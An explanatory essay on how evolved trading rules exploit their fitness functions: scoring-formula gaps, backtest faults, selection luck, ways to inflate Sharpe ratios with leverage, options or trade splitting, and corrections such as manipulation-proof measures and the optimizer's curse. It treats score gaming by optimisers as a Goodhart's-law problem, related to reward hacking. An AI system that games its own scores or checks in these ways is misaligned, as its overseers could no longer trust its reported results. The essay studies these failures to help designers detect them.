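# Fitness Functions as Proxy Objectives: How Evolved Trading Systems Exploit Their Scoring Rules

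## Evolutionary search, backtests and proxy objectives

Genetic programming produces computer programs by generating many random ones, scoring each on a task, and building new programs from pieces of the better ones. After some tens of rounds, the best programs usually score far higher than any in the random starting set. John Koza developed the method in the early 1990s, and finance researchers soon applied it to trading rules, which are instructions for buying and selling an asset based on its past prices. The fitness function, which the designer writes beforehand, is the formula that determines which programs survive. For a trading rule, it is commonly some version of the profit the rule would have made on historical prices. But the designer wants profit on future prices, after costs and at a tolerable risk. Much of the trouble with evolved trading systems comes from the difference between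 the two.

### One generation of a search

In *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules*, Allen and Karjalainen (1999) looked for rules that would beat the S&P 500 index of American shares, using daily prices from 1928 to 1995. Under each rule, the investor holds the index on some days and earns the risk-free rate of Treasury bills on the others.

Each rule is a tree. In a simple one, the top node is a "greater than" sign with two branches, today's closing price and the average closing price of the past 50 days. If today's price is higher, the tree returns "true" and the investor holds the index the next day; otherwise the investor stays out. Trees can combine several such comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", so they can grow into long, barely readable conditions. Allen and Karjalainen capped theirs at 100 nodes.

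The search starts from 500 random trees. The computer applies each tree to five years of prices, say 1929 to 1933, and works out what an investor who followed it would have earned. Such a simulation on historical data is a backtest. The fitness function turns the result into one number, the excess return over buying the index and holding it:

fitness = (index returns on days in) + (risk-free returns on days out) + n × log((1 − c) / (1 + c)) − (buy-and-hold return)

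Here n is the number of round trips (a purchase and the sale that follows it) and c is the cost of a single trade as a fraction of the price. All returns are logarithmic, so they add up over time. At a cost of 0.25% per trade, the third term lowers the score by about half a percentage point per round trip.

To create a new rule, the computer draws two parents at random, with odds that favour higher scores. It replaces a random branch of one parent with a branch of the same type from the other, an operation called crossover. In one of Allen and Karjalainen's illustrations, crossover combines a condition from each parent into a rule that signals "buy" only when the price is above both its 50-day average and its highest close of the past 30 days. Occasionally the computer inserts a new random branch instead, which is called mutation. It then scores the new rule and substitutes it for an old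 one, chosen at random with odds that make lower-scoring rules more likely to be replaced. Five hundred such replacements make up one generation.

After each generation, the computer tests the top rule on two further years of prices, 1934 and 1935 in this example, and saves it if it does better there than any rule saved before. The search stops after 50 generations, or earlier if 25 pass without an improvement. A single run can therefore score 25,500 rules to produce one winner, and Allen and Karjalainen made 100 runs at each level of trading costs.

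Dempster and Jones (2001), in *A real-time adaptive trading system using genetic programming*, used essentially the same cycle of scoring, crossover and mutation to evolve combinations of ready-made technical indicators for trading pounds against dollars. Their population was only 100, and they exempted the top 5% from mutation.

### What a backtest measures

Suppose a trading rule is applied to a $1,000 account for a year. Four round trips gain $120 before costs. Each costs $5, or $20 in total, so the net profit is $100, or 10%.

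Transaction costs include fees, the spread between buying and selling prices, and the price movement between the decision and the trade. Dempster and Jones asked currency traders at several institutions about these costs, then charged their simulated trades between 2.5 and 5 pips, depending on the time of day. A pip is a hundredth of a cent, and the lower charge comes to roughly $165 on a trade of $1 million. Small costs like these affect which rules a search produces. When Allen and Karjalainen set the cost of a trade at 0.1%, the evolved rules made an average of 18 trades a year. The average fell to 3.8 at a cost of 0.25% and to 1.4 at 0.5%.

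The account climbed to $1,150 and then fell to $1,035 before ending at $1,100. That 10% fall from a peak to the following low is called a drawdown. Dempster and Jones argue that a working trader cares more about the largest drawdown than about the general variability of returns, because a long losing streak prompts backers to withdraw their capital.

The Sharpe ratio measures performance against variability by dividing the mean return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of returns. If an account returns 10% a year with a standard deviation of 16%, and Treasury bills pay 2%, the ratio is (10 − 2) / 16, or 0.5. Gundersen (2022), in *The Sharpe Ratio*, points out that the ratio computed from realised returns is, up to a scaling constant, the t-statistic used to test whether an average differs from zero. For one year of daily data, the annual ratio and the t-statistic are equal.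 Chance alone could easily produce a t-statistic of 0.5, and a trading rule with a steady ratio of 0.5 would need about 16 years of data to reach the customary threshold of 2.

The design window, which statisticians call in-sample data, is the period on which a search scores and selects its candidates. A held-out window, or out-of-sample period, plays no part in the selection. In Allen and Karjalainen's earliest runs, the design window covered the seven years from 1929 to 1935, and the held-out window covered the sixty years from 1936 to 1995. The design window includes the two selection years because the researchers used them to choose which rule to keep, although they did not use them to breed the rules.

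### Why the designer needs a proxy

Nobody can measure a trading rule's future profit during the search, so the fitness function has to use a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that replaces the intended goal. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe the general case of a selector who has a goal G but lacks the knowledge to act on it, and so accepts every state in which some metric M exceeds a threshold. In a trading search, M is the backtest score and G is the rule's future profit.

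A trading rule's backtest score can be a poor guide to its later returns. American shares fell steeply in the early 1930s, so a rule that kept an investor out of the market in those years scored well. The ten rules that Allen and Karjalainen obtained from 1929–1935 data were in the market on only about one day in ten over the next six decades, and they trailed buy-and-hold by an average of 3.4 percentage points a year.

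The general problem is usually called Goodhart's law. The law comes from *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a paper first presented in 1975 that examined Britain's unhappy experience with a new system of monetary control. Under the law, a regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This also applies to backtests, even though past prices, such as those of 1931, cannot react to a trading rule as banks and borrowers can react to a monetary target. Some of the effects that Manheim and Garrabrant group under the law require only selection on an imperfect measure, without an opponent or any change of behaviour.

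### Formula gaps, evaluator faults and selection luck

When an evolved trading rule has an excellent score but is of little use, the cause may be the scoring formula, the backtesting software that computes the score, or chance.

A formula gap exists when the score omits or misweighs something the designer cares about, even if the computer measures everything perfectly. In *Evolving Financial Trading Strategies with Vectorial Genetic Programming*, Menoita and Silva (2025) evolved trading rules for two American shares and a Portuguese index, and first scored them by return on investment. Some programs never traded, and their return of zero ranked above that of every program that lost money. Menoita and Silva wanted strategies that traded, which their formula had left out, so they gave inactive programs the worst possible score. They also multiplied positive returns by the win rate, the proportion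 of trades that made money. Doing the same to negative returns would have made a 10% loss with a win rate of 0.2 count as a 2% loss. Not trading was arguably not a failure, since it is the best policy available in a market without usable patterns.

An evaluator fault is an error in the simulator, data or code that makes it misrepresent the real task. *GP-evolved Technical Trading Rules Can Outperform Buy and Hold* reports success against the index, "at least if dividends are excluded from stock returns". Excluding dividends helps rules that spend time in cash, because only shareholders collect them. If dividends run at 3% a year and a rule is in cash 40% of the time, leaving them out overstates its advantage by 1.2 percentage points a year. Recording errors can do more damage. Dempster and Jones screened their currency data for quotes more than 500 pips away from the previous one. A rule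 that bought a $1 million position at a single false quote of that size would have been credited with about $33,000. Kostadinov, in *Evolving Trading Strategies With Genetic Programming*, lists other hazards of this kind, including survivorship bias, which arises when failed companies are missing from the historical data.

Selection luck is the part of a winning rule's score that came from chance and will not recur. If 500 rules trade on random days and each has an even chance of beating the index in any year, about 16 will beat it five years running, and a search that keeps the best rule will keep one of those. Real candidates may have some merit, but selecting on a noisy measure still means selecting partly for noise, as Manheim and Garrabrant explain. At a trading cost of 0.25%, Allen and Karjalainen saved 89 rules, all of which had beaten the index in their selection years. Only 17 beat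 it in the held-out years, and the average rule trailed it by about two percentage points a year. Luck is a natural explanation, but this result alone cannot establish it, because it is quite possible that a real pattern disappeared during test periods of up to sixty years.

These causes call for different remedies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers working with evolutionary algorithms, also treats misspecified fitness functions separately from simulation bugs. Karl Sims encountered both when he evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s. When he scored creatures on their average speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. He had to change the test so that each creature settled before the measurement began. When he bred swimmers, some gained free energy from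 errors in the simulator's arithmetic by twitching small body parts, and the remedy was to repair the simulator.

In trading, a designer who misjudges the cause can waste a lot of effort on the wrong fix. Testing on a held-out window is a sensible check on luck, but a rule that profits from missing dividends will still pass if the later prices omit them too. Better data will not add a drawdown penalty that the formula lacks. With a more elaborate formula, the search can still pick the luckiest of 25,500 candidates.

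### Selection without intent

Researchers often say that an evolved program "exploits" its fitness function, or "cheats". These words describe a result of selection, which involves no intent at any stage. In Menoita and Silva's system, a program produces a number for each day: 1 or more means buy, −1 or less means sell, and anything in between means hold. The available building blocks included the sine function, which stays between −1 and 1, so a formula with a sine at its root practically never trades. A set of 3,000 random formulas is almost certain to include some like this. A score based on return ranks them above every formula that loses money, and the breeding step copies their parts into the next generation. The formula contains no estimate of risk and no information about how the computer will score it.

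A loophole here is any way to raise the score without serving the intended goal. Lehman and colleagues observe that loopholes are often functionally simpler than the intended behaviour, which helps to explain why a search without foresight finds them so readily. For example, a trading rule that does nothing needs only one node of a tree, while a profitable forecast of share prices, if one exists, probably needs many.

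### Kinds of evidence

The evidence is of four kinds, which support different claims. Theorists can prove that selection on a noisy score must produce disappointment under stated assumptions, but they cannot determine from theory alone how noisy the scores of actual trading rules are. Experiments are the best guide to causes because researchers can change the formula while holding the data and the search fixed. Their weakness is their small scale. Menoita and Silva, short of computing time, made 10 runs per experiment where 30 is usual. Case reports show that a failure can happen and often reveal the exact mechanism, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Lehman and colleagues, for example, chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a collection of "greatest hits". Track records, which follow strategies after their designers have selected them, come closest to measuring the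 intended goal. But a poor record may reflect a formula gap, an evaluator fault, bad luck or a changed market, and the returns alone seldom reveal which.

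## What net profit, the Sharpe ratio and added terms reward

A designer can find a formula gap by arithmetic alone, even when the backtest has correct prices, realistic costs and no software errors. The designer scores two strategies and checks whether an investor would rather own the one with the higher score. For all the usual formulas, it is easy to construct a pair in which the investor would prefer the lower-scoring strategy.

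### Net profit

Net profit doesn't show how a strategy earned its money. A strategy can raise its net profit through leverage, which means trading with borrowed money. Suppose a rule earns 8% over the design window and borrowing costs 3%. An investor who borrows four dollars for every dollar of their own earns 5 × 8% − 4 × 3%, or 28%. The score has more than tripled, although the rule forecasts prices no better. At that leverage, a 20% fall in the position wipes out the account, but this risk doesn't affect the score if prices never fell that far in the design window.

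Whether a score adds or compounds returns affects how much leverage it rewards. Suppose a rule alternately gains 10% and loses 8%. If the score adds the percentages, each pair of trades contributes 2 points, or 10 points at five times leverage (ignoring interest). Compounding reverses the ranking. Without leverage, a dollar becomes 1.10 × 0.92, or $1.012, while at five times leverage it becomes 1.50 × 0.60, or $0.90. A compounded score, like the sum of logarithmic returns that Allen and Karjalainen used, therefore stops rewarding extra leverage beyond a limit, which is 1.25 times in this case. But the limit depends on the losses in the design window, and it is very high when the window is calm.

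A single lucky trade can also decide the ranking. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.61%, and Kostadinov points out that one short sale (a bet on falling prices) before that day could make up for years of small losses. Suppose one rule makes 100 trades of equal size and gains 0.1% on each, for a total of 10%. Another loses 0.1% on 99 trades and gains 22.6% on a short sale that covers the crash, for a total of 12.7%. Net profit ranks the second rule higher, though it would have lost 9.9% without the short sale. Kostadinov prefers to start with the expected value per trade, which is the average win times the probability of winning, minus the average loss times the probability of losing. A lucky trade can still decide the ranking under this measure, because with trades of equal size the expected value is net profit divided by the number of trades. One trade that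 gains 20% therefore beats a hundred that gain 1% each.

In a rising market, the top strategy may simply buy on the first day and hold to the end, an outcome Kostadinov describes as not uncommon. If each purchase or sale costs 0.25%, holding costs half a percentage point. Making 20 round trips costs 10 points, so a rule that trades that often has to earn 9.5 points from its timing to match buy-and-hold. Subtracting the buy-and-hold return, as Allen and Karjalainen did, does not change the ranking, because it lowers every candidate's score by the same amount. Buy-and-hold may well be the most profitable strategy available, and a designer who is disappointed by it presumably wanted something other than profit, such as returns that do not depend on the market.

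### The Sharpe ratio

Doubling a position doubles both its mean excess return and its standard deviation, so the Sharpe ratio does not change. A strategy whose returns have a standard deviation of 5% can score the same as a version ten times the size, with a standard deviation of 50%. In practice, investors borrow at more than the risk-free rate, so leverage lowers the ratio a little. A search that maximises the ratio therefore gains nothing from borrowing, but the only penalty is for the interest, not for the larger swings in returns.

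The standard deviation treats gains above the average as risk. Suppose two strategies return 1%, 2%, 3% and 2% in their first four years. In the fifth year, strategy A returns 12% and strategy B returns 4%. With a risk-free rate of zero, and a standard deviation that treats the five years as the whole population, the ratios are:

A: 4.0 / 4.05 = 0.99

B: 2.4 / 1.02 = 2.35

A at least matched B's return every year and gained 21% in total, against 13% for B. Yet B's Sharpe ratio is more than twice A's. A's ratio would have peaked at about 3.2 with a fifth-year return of 2.25%, and any higher return would have lowered it. A loss of 1.1% in the fifth year would have given A the same ratio as its actual gain of 12%.

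Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, found the same effect in real share prices. They imagined an analyst who knows in advance which American companies will do better than others in the same industry. The analyst buys the better half of each industry and sells the worse half short. Between 1981 and 1999, this strategy made money every year in every industry, with a typical average return of about 64% a year. Yet its Sharpe ratio for utilities was only about 2.5, and a fund split equally across all the industries would have reached 4.26. The ratio was held down entirely by variation in the size of the yearly gains.

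### Raising the ratio without skill

Since very good years lower the Sharpe ratio, a manager can raise it by selling call options. The buyer of a call has the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, the strike. The seller collects a premium and gives up any gains above the strike. A put option is the right to sell at the strike, so its seller collects a premium and takes on the buyer's losses below it.

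Goetzmann and colleagues calculated the effect for an index with an expected return of 15% a year, a volatility of 15% and a risk-free rate of 5%. Holding the index for a year gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. If the manager also sells 0.843 calls per unit of the index, at a strike about 1% above the current price, the ratio rises to 0.731. It reaches 0.743 with 0.77 calls at a strike 12% above the current price and 2.58 puts at a strike 12% below it. No combination of options on the index can raise it above 0.748.

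At the model's option prices, the portfolio with calls and puts gains about 15% when the index rises 10%, and 22% when the index rises 30%. When the index falls 30%, it loses about 75%. A trading rule can produce a similar pattern without options by buying more as the price falls and selling as it recovers.

These improvements are modest when the calculation uses the true odds of every outcome. The S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.450 from 1926 to 2000, and if returns follow a normal distribution, the highest ratio that options can achieve is 0.474. The distortion is much larger in a short record that happens to contain no crash.

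Goetzmann and colleagues call this kind of manipulation static, because the manager chooses the position once. Dynamic manipulation depends on the results so far. If the average excess return to date is positive, the manager maximises the ratio for the whole period by aiming for a future excess return of

future mean = past mean × (1 + 1/S²past) / (1 + 1/S²future)

where S is the Sharpe ratio. Take a record with a standard deviation of 15%, 40% of the way through the period, and suppose the best ratio available from now on is 0.6. If the past mean is only 2% a year, the formula gives a target of about 30%. Compared with carrying on at the old level of risk, this lifts the ratio for the whole period from 0.40 to 0.45, at the price of raising future volatility from 15% to about 50%. If the past mean is negative, the ratio keeps rising with leverage, although most of the benefit comes early.

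After a good start, reducing risk can raise the Sharpe ratio, but moving entirely into cash can lower it. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives the example of a manager who makes a lucky early gain and then holds only risk-free assets. With a past mean of 14% and the other figures as before, moving entirely into cash would give a ratio of 0.48 for the whole period, compared with 0.72 for carrying on as usual. An evolutionary search can produce such patterns whenever a rule's position sizes can depend on its own earlier profits.

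### Hidden tail risk

Suppose a strategy gains 1% a month with probability 0.99 and loses everything with probability 0.01. Its expected return is 0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 100%, or −0.01% a month, which is slightly worse than holding cash. The probability of no loss in 60 months is 0.99 to the power of 60, or 0.55. In that case, the account has grown by 82%, and the monthly returns have a standard deviation of zero, so the Sharpe ratio is infinite.

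The Sharpe ratio measures past returns correctly but leaves out losses that could have happened and did not. Running many strategies through one backtest does not help much if they all depend on the same crash not happening, because they will survive or fail together.

The economist Andrew Lo invented a hypothetical fund called Capital Decimation Partners to illustrate the danger. The fund sold put options on the S&P 500 with strikes about 7% below the market. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, it would have turned $100 million into $2.7 billion between 1992 and 1999 without a losing year. The market never fell far enough in the 1990s to ruin it.

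*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) proves that a manager with no skill can produce any chosen series of excess returns with a probability of at least 1 divided by the product of the growth factors. Suppose the manager has $100 and wants an excess return of 10%, which is a growth factor of 1.1. They sell 110 options that each pay $1 if some event occurs, and choose an event unlikely enough that each option sells for 9.1 cents. The sale brings in $10, so the fund holds $110, exactly enough to pay every buyer. The fund keeps the $110 if the event does not occur and is left with nothing if it does. If the options are fairly priced, the fund survives with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%.

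A strategy without skill can therefore produce ten years of 10% excess returns with a probability of at least 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 39%. For 60 months of 1% monthly excess returns, the same formula gives 55.0%. The strategy with a 1% monthly risk of ruin has a slightly lower probability, 54.7%, because its odds are slightly worse than fair.

Foster and Young add that investors fare the same whether such a manager is a fraud or sincerely believes in the strategy. The argument also applies to an evolved rule. If its trades resemble selling insurance, a backtest over a period without a disaster will record only the premiums.

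### Frequency terms

A strategy that trades twice in ten years gives the designer little evidence to judge it by, so many scores include a frequency term. The simplest is a minimum number of trades, such as 50. A strategy with a $10,000 account can meet it with one trade of $9,951 and 49 trades of $1. If each purchase or sale costs 0.25%, the small trades cost about 25 cents in total, and the result still depends almost entirely on the large one. A minimum trade size prevents this, but the strategy can still divide the large trade into 50 equal purchases a minute apart.

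Other scores increase smoothly with the number of trades, n:

score = (mean return per trade / standard deviation per trade) × √n

This is a t-statistic, and it includes the factor √n because an average over many independent trades is more reliable than an average over a few. A rule that makes 25 trades with a mean return of 1% and a standard deviation of 4% scores 0.25 × 5, or 1.25. If every trade is split into four identical smaller ones, the mean, the standard deviation and the total profit stay the same, but n rises to 100 and the score doubles to 2.5, above the customary threshold of 2. The score rises because the formula treats the four parts as independent trades, although they are copies of the same trade.

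The same square root appears in the annual Sharpe ratio. Gundersen multiplies a daily ratio by √252, for 252 trading days in a year, and an hourly one by √(24 × 252). The trading rule cannot affect the number of periods, which comes from the calendar, but it does affect the number of trades, so mutation and crossover can increase that number.

Kostadinov recommends adding a term for the number of trades to guard against rules with a few lucky wins, but warns that it favours many short trades and needs realistic trading costs. These costs limit pointless buying and selling. They are less effective against splitting one trade into several smaller ones, because four quarter-sized trades at 0.25% cost the same as one full-sized trade at that rate. Only a fixed fee per order makes splitting more expensive.

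### Consistency terms

Because investors like steady results, a designer may reward the share of trades, days or months that end in profit. The classic way to win often without an advantage is the martingale, a betting system that doubles the stake after each loss.

Suppose the gambler bets $1 on a fair coin and doubles the stake after every loss until a win or ten losses in a row. A win recovers the earlier losses and leaves a profit of $1. Ten losses cost 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512, or $1,023, which is the whole bankroll. The chance of ten losses is 1 in 1,024, so the gambler wins 99.9% of rounds. The expected profit is (1,023/1,024) × $1 − (1/1,024) × $1,023, which is zero. At one round per trading day, a year has about 250 rounds, and the gambler has a 78% chance of winning all of them. A gambler who does so makes $1 every day, for a total of $250 on a bankroll of $1,023.

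The system looks consistent only when the score counts complete rounds, as happens when a backtest treats a position as a single trade even though the rule has enlarged it several times. A term that counted individual tosses would show a win rate of about 50%, and the system would gain nothing from it. The effect of a drawdown term also depends on what it counts. Over 250 rounds, there is a 62% chance that at least one round opens with eight straight losses, at which point the account is $255 down. A drawdown term would record this only if it included losses on open positions, not just the result of each completed round.

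### Composite scores as exchange rates

Designers usually respond to such problems by combining several measures. The weights in a composite score then act as exchange rates: they determine how much profit a strategy can give up for a smaller drawdown or a larger number of trades. Consider the formula

score = profit − a × largest drawdown + b × number of trades

with profit and drawdown in percent. The table compares three strategies under it. The one with four round trips is the $1,000 account from the earlier backtest example.

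| Strategy | Profit | Drawdown | Trades | Score (a = 0.5, b = 0) | Score (a = 2, b = 0) | Score (a = 0.5, b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trades | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Four round trips | 10 | 10 | 4 | **5** | −10 | 5.4 |
| Many small trades | 1 | 2 | 100 | 0 | −3 | **10** |

Each set of weights ranks a different strategy first. When a is 2, one point of drawdown cancels two points of profit, so any strategy whose drawdown exceeds half its profit ranks below doing nothing. When b is 0.1, ten trades add as much to the score as one percentage point of profit, even if the trades serve no purpose.

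A pure risk term has the same weakness in its extreme form, because never trading produces no drawdown and no variance, and no strategy can improve on that. Dividing profit by drawdown can still favor a strategy that barely trades. For the $1,000 account, the ratio in dollars is 100/115, or 0.87. A strategy that makes one small trade, dips by $1 and ends with a gain of $5 has a ratio of 5.

Kostadinov warns that the term with the largest numbers will dominate a combined score. This is true of sums, where a term in the hundreds of dollars hardly matters beside one in the tens of thousands. But his own example is total return divided by average loss, and the warning is mistaken there because halving the average loss doubles the score whatever the units. For sums, he suggests rescaling each term so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst 0. The relative weight of the terms then depends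 on the population. If one candidate has an enormous profit, the others' profit scores fall close together, and small differences in drawdown decide their ranking. He also recommends multi-objective searches, which avoid a single number and favour candidates that no other candidate beats on every measure at once. With profit and drawdown as the measures, a strategy that never trades would still keep its place unless another strategy made money without any drawdown.

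A composite score from practice shows how an exchange rate can go wrong. Jared Broad of QuantConnect, an online platform for trading algorithms, asked users to comment on a score for deciding which algorithms to admit to a marketplace. The score combined two measures of return against risk. The Sortino ratio divides return by the variability of losses only, and the other measure divides return by the largest drawdown. After rescaling both, the formula multiplied their sum by a turnover factor, which reached its maximum of 1 when an algorithm traded its whole portfolio's value every day:

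score = [turnover factor × (Sortino term + drawdown term) + 10] / 20

One user compared two hypothetical strategies. The first traded all day and had a poor Sortino ratio of 0.35 and a return-to-drawdown ratio of 0.25. The second replaced its portfolio every two weeks and had ratios of 2 and 1.5. The formula gave the first strategy a score of 0.55 and the second 0.52, because a tenfold difference in turnover outweighed the second strategy's risk-adjusted returns, which were about six times higher.

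The same user noticed that an algorithm could satisfy the turnover term by holding an S&P 500 index fund and selling and rebuying it every day. Broad tried this and scored 55 out of 100. The user then reduced the time out of the market to one minute a day and scored 60. The constant in the formula also gave an algorithm that never traded a score of 10/20, or 50%, until QuantConnect shifted the scale to start from zero.

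Broad included the turnover term to exclude strategies like "buy Apple in 1998", whose profits rest on one fortunate choice. He also said that large institutional buyers prefer active strategies because they can switch them off quickly when performance changes. Turnover was therefore partly a goal in itself, though the formula probably did not reward it at the right rate. He added the drawdown measure to catch martingales and sellers of put options, whose records can be almost perfect apart from one enormous loss. The measure can catch them only if that loss falls within the backtest.

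### The manipulation-proof measure

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch later looked for a score that a manager without skill could not raise, and published one in 2007 in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*. The paper also showed that gaming can substantially distort popular measures even when transaction costs are high. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, summarises the paper's three general strategies for gaming a measure. A manager can change the shape of the return distribution, for example by selling options. A manager can also vary the risk over time when the measure assumes constant risk, or trade in ways that cause errors in the measure's estimates.

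As Rácz explains, a manipulation-proof measure has to meet four conditions:

- It produces a single number by which to rank strategies.
- It depends on percentage returns and not on the amount of money invested.
- Investors without special information cannot expect a higher score from departing from the benchmark, such as a market index, while informed investors can.
- It is consistent with the standard theory of market equilibrium.

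These conditions restrict the mathematical form. The score has to rise with every return, which rules out the Sharpe ratio's treatment of large gains. It has to be concave, meaning that each additional gain counts for a little less and each additional loss for a little more, so that leverage is not free. It also has to add up separately over time, which removes the advantage of adjusting risk to past results. Consistency with equilibrium theory leads to a power function, and the measure is

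Θ = 1 / ((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[ (1/T) × Σ ((1 + rₜ) / (1 + fₜ))^(1−ρ) ]

The sum runs over T periods, each Δt years long. In each period t, the strategy returns rₜ and a risk-free asset returns fₜ. The constant ρ expresses risk aversion. Θ is an annual rate, so a strategy that scores 3% is as good as a riskless asset that pays 3 percentage points more than the risk-free rate.

With ρ at 3 and a risk-free rate of zero, Θ is 3.7% for the series 1, 2, 3, 2, 12% and 2.4% for the series 1, 2, 3, 2, 4%, so the better strategy now ranks first. A strategy that gains 5% a year for nine years and loses 35% in the tenth has an average return of 1% and a slightly positive Sharpe ratio of 0.08, but its Θ is −2.6%, which is worse than holding no position.

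When returns follow a bell curve, Θ is roughly the mean excess return minus ρ/2 times the variance. An index with a mean excess return of 6% and a standard deviation of 16% scores about 2.2% when ρ is 3. Doubling the position doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the score drops to about −3.4%. The choice of ρ therefore determines how much extra return is needed to offset added risk. Under the 2007 article's approach, a designer can calculate the value of ρ at which the benchmark is the best holding for an investor without special information, so the choice is not entirely a matter of taste. According to Rácz, the article used values between 2 and 4.

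The measure penalizes rare disasters less than its name might suggest. Maillard calculated how the penalty changes with skewness, a statistic for asymmetry that is negative when a distribution has a long tail of losses. With ρ at 3 and a monthly standard deviation of 6%, the deduction for risk is 0.54 percentage points a month. Each unit of negative skewness raises that deduction by only about 3%, which lowers the strategy's score by about 0.2 percentage points a year. The penalty becomes substantial only at high volatility or high values of ρ.

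A disaster that has not yet happened does not lower Θ. The strategy that gains 1% a month until it loses everything has a Θ of 11.9% a year after 60 good months, whatever the value of ρ. The guarantee concerns an uninformed investor's average score over good and bad luck, but a designer sees only one history, and a search selects the candidates that did well in it.

False returns also remain a problem. Managers who hold assets without a regular market price can report smoothed values, so that a gain and a loss appear as two average years. Under the formula, smoothing can improve a manipulation-proof score, although Rácz writes that it cannot. With ρ at 3, returns of +10% and −10% score −1.5%. If the manager instead reports a loss of 0.5% in both years, which leads to the same final value, the score improves to −0.5%. In a backtest, stale prices would have the same effect. False returns are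 an evaluator fault, which no formula that takes the returns as given can repair.

Rácz describes an additional check, the doubt ratio, which estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to choose the strategy's record. It is roughly twice the mean excess return divided by the variance, plus 1, so an unnaturally smooth record has a very high ratio. Brown and colleagues, who devised it, found ratios above 150 in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical tests also flagged about 80% of the 34. The monthly 1% strategy would fail this check because its variance is zero. But Foster and Young's unskilled manager can stay far below 150 by adding the fake gains to an ordinary index fund. If the index has a mean excess return of 6% and a standard deviation of 16%, adding 10% a year raises the doubt ratio from 5.7 to about 13.5.

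Foster and Young conclude in the published version of *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their return histories. Investors also need to know the positions and strategies behind the returns. The designer of an evolved trading rule has an advantage over most hedge fund investors, because the rule is a program the designer can run on invented prices, including a crash that the historical data do not contain.

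## Why stronger selection widens the gap between score and goal

An evolutionary search scores thousands of strategies and keeps the one with the highest score. The more strategies it scores, the further the winner's score tends to exceed its real value, even when the scoring formula is sound and chance is the only source of error.

### The best of many worthless rules

Suppose every candidate in a search is worthless, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The measured ratios will still differ from zero, because a backtest covers only a few years. Since the Sharpe ratio is a rescaled t-statistic, an annual ratio measured over T years has a standard error of about 1/√T, which is 0.45 for five years of data. If the errors are normally distributed, about one candidate in six will have a measured ratio above 0.45, and one in 100 will have a measured ratio above 1.04.

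A designer who tests one rule will probably see nothing remarkable. A designer who tests 100 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one above 1.04. The best of N rules therefore tends to lie near the level that one rule in N exceeds. Its average is slightly higher than that level, because the winner sometimes lands far above it but seldom far below. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, gives the usual approximation, which Bailey and López de Prado use in their deflated Sharpe ratio, a correction for the number of trials. In units of the standard error, the expected best score is

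K(N) = (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve below which a share p of all values lies, γ is Euler's constant (0.577) and e is 2.718. The first term contains the one-in-N level, and the second corrects for the occasional very high winner. K is 2.53 for 100 rules and 3.86 for 10,000. Multiplying K by 0.45 gives an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.13 for the best of 100 worthless rules and about 1.73 for the best of 10,000. Even the lower ratio corresponds to a t-statistic of 2.5, which would pass the usual significance test if the designer ignored the other 99 rules.

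The chance that a normal variable exceeds x standard deviations falls roughly like e^(−x²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 ln N), so K grows at about that rate, very slowly but without limit. Adding data reduces the luck faster than cutting trials does. With 20 years of data instead of five, the standard error halves and the best of 100 trials scores only 0.57.

These figures assume independent candidates. Evolved rules share branches with their parents and often hold the same positions, so a large population may contain few distinct bets. In searches run by language models, Gençay found that 100 trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent return streams. The best of so few worthless rules would show about 0.6. But breeding can also raise the best score. If a rule scored well because it happened to be out of the market in one terrible week, its offspring can inherit the condition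 that kept it out, then add luck of their own. K(N) is therefore a useful benchmark for an evolutionary search, but not a strict upper or lower limit.

### Real skill and the optimizer's curse

Now suppose that some rules have merit, and that true Sharpe ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The measured ratios vary more because they include luck. Their variance is 0.09 from skill plus 0.20 from luck, or 0.29, which gives a standard deviation of 0.54. The best of 100 rules has an expected measured ratio of 2.53 × 0.54, or about 1.36. Skill accounts for 0.09/0.29, or 31%, of the variance. If skill and luck are normally distributed, it also accounts for 31% of the winner's score on average, so the winner's expected true Sharpe ratio is about 0.42.

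| Rules scored | Best score if none has skill | Best score if some have skill | True value of that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.36 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.75 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 2.08 | 0.65 |

The winner's true value rises with every row, so selection works, but the overstatement also rises, from 0.94 with 100 rules to 1.43 with 10,000. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article. Even if every estimate is unbiased before the choice, picking an option because its estimate is the highest introduces bias, so whoever picks it should expect it to be worth less than estimated.

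Manheim and Garrabrant write that this kind of divergence "cannot be avoided". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, using Bayes' rule. Both descriptions fit the example. Bayes' rule correctly lowers the forecast from 1.36 to 0.42, but if all the trading rules have equally long records, it lowers every forecast in the same proportion and the same trading rule is still selected.

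The correction can change the winner when records differ in length. A ratio of 1.3 over two years shrinks to about 0.20, while a ratio of 0.8 over ten years shrinks to 0.38, so the system with the lower score is the better choice. The correction requires an estimate of how much true skill varies, which designers seldom have. If the standard deviation of true ratios were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the best of 100 systems would still score 1.16, but its expected true ratio would be only 0.06.

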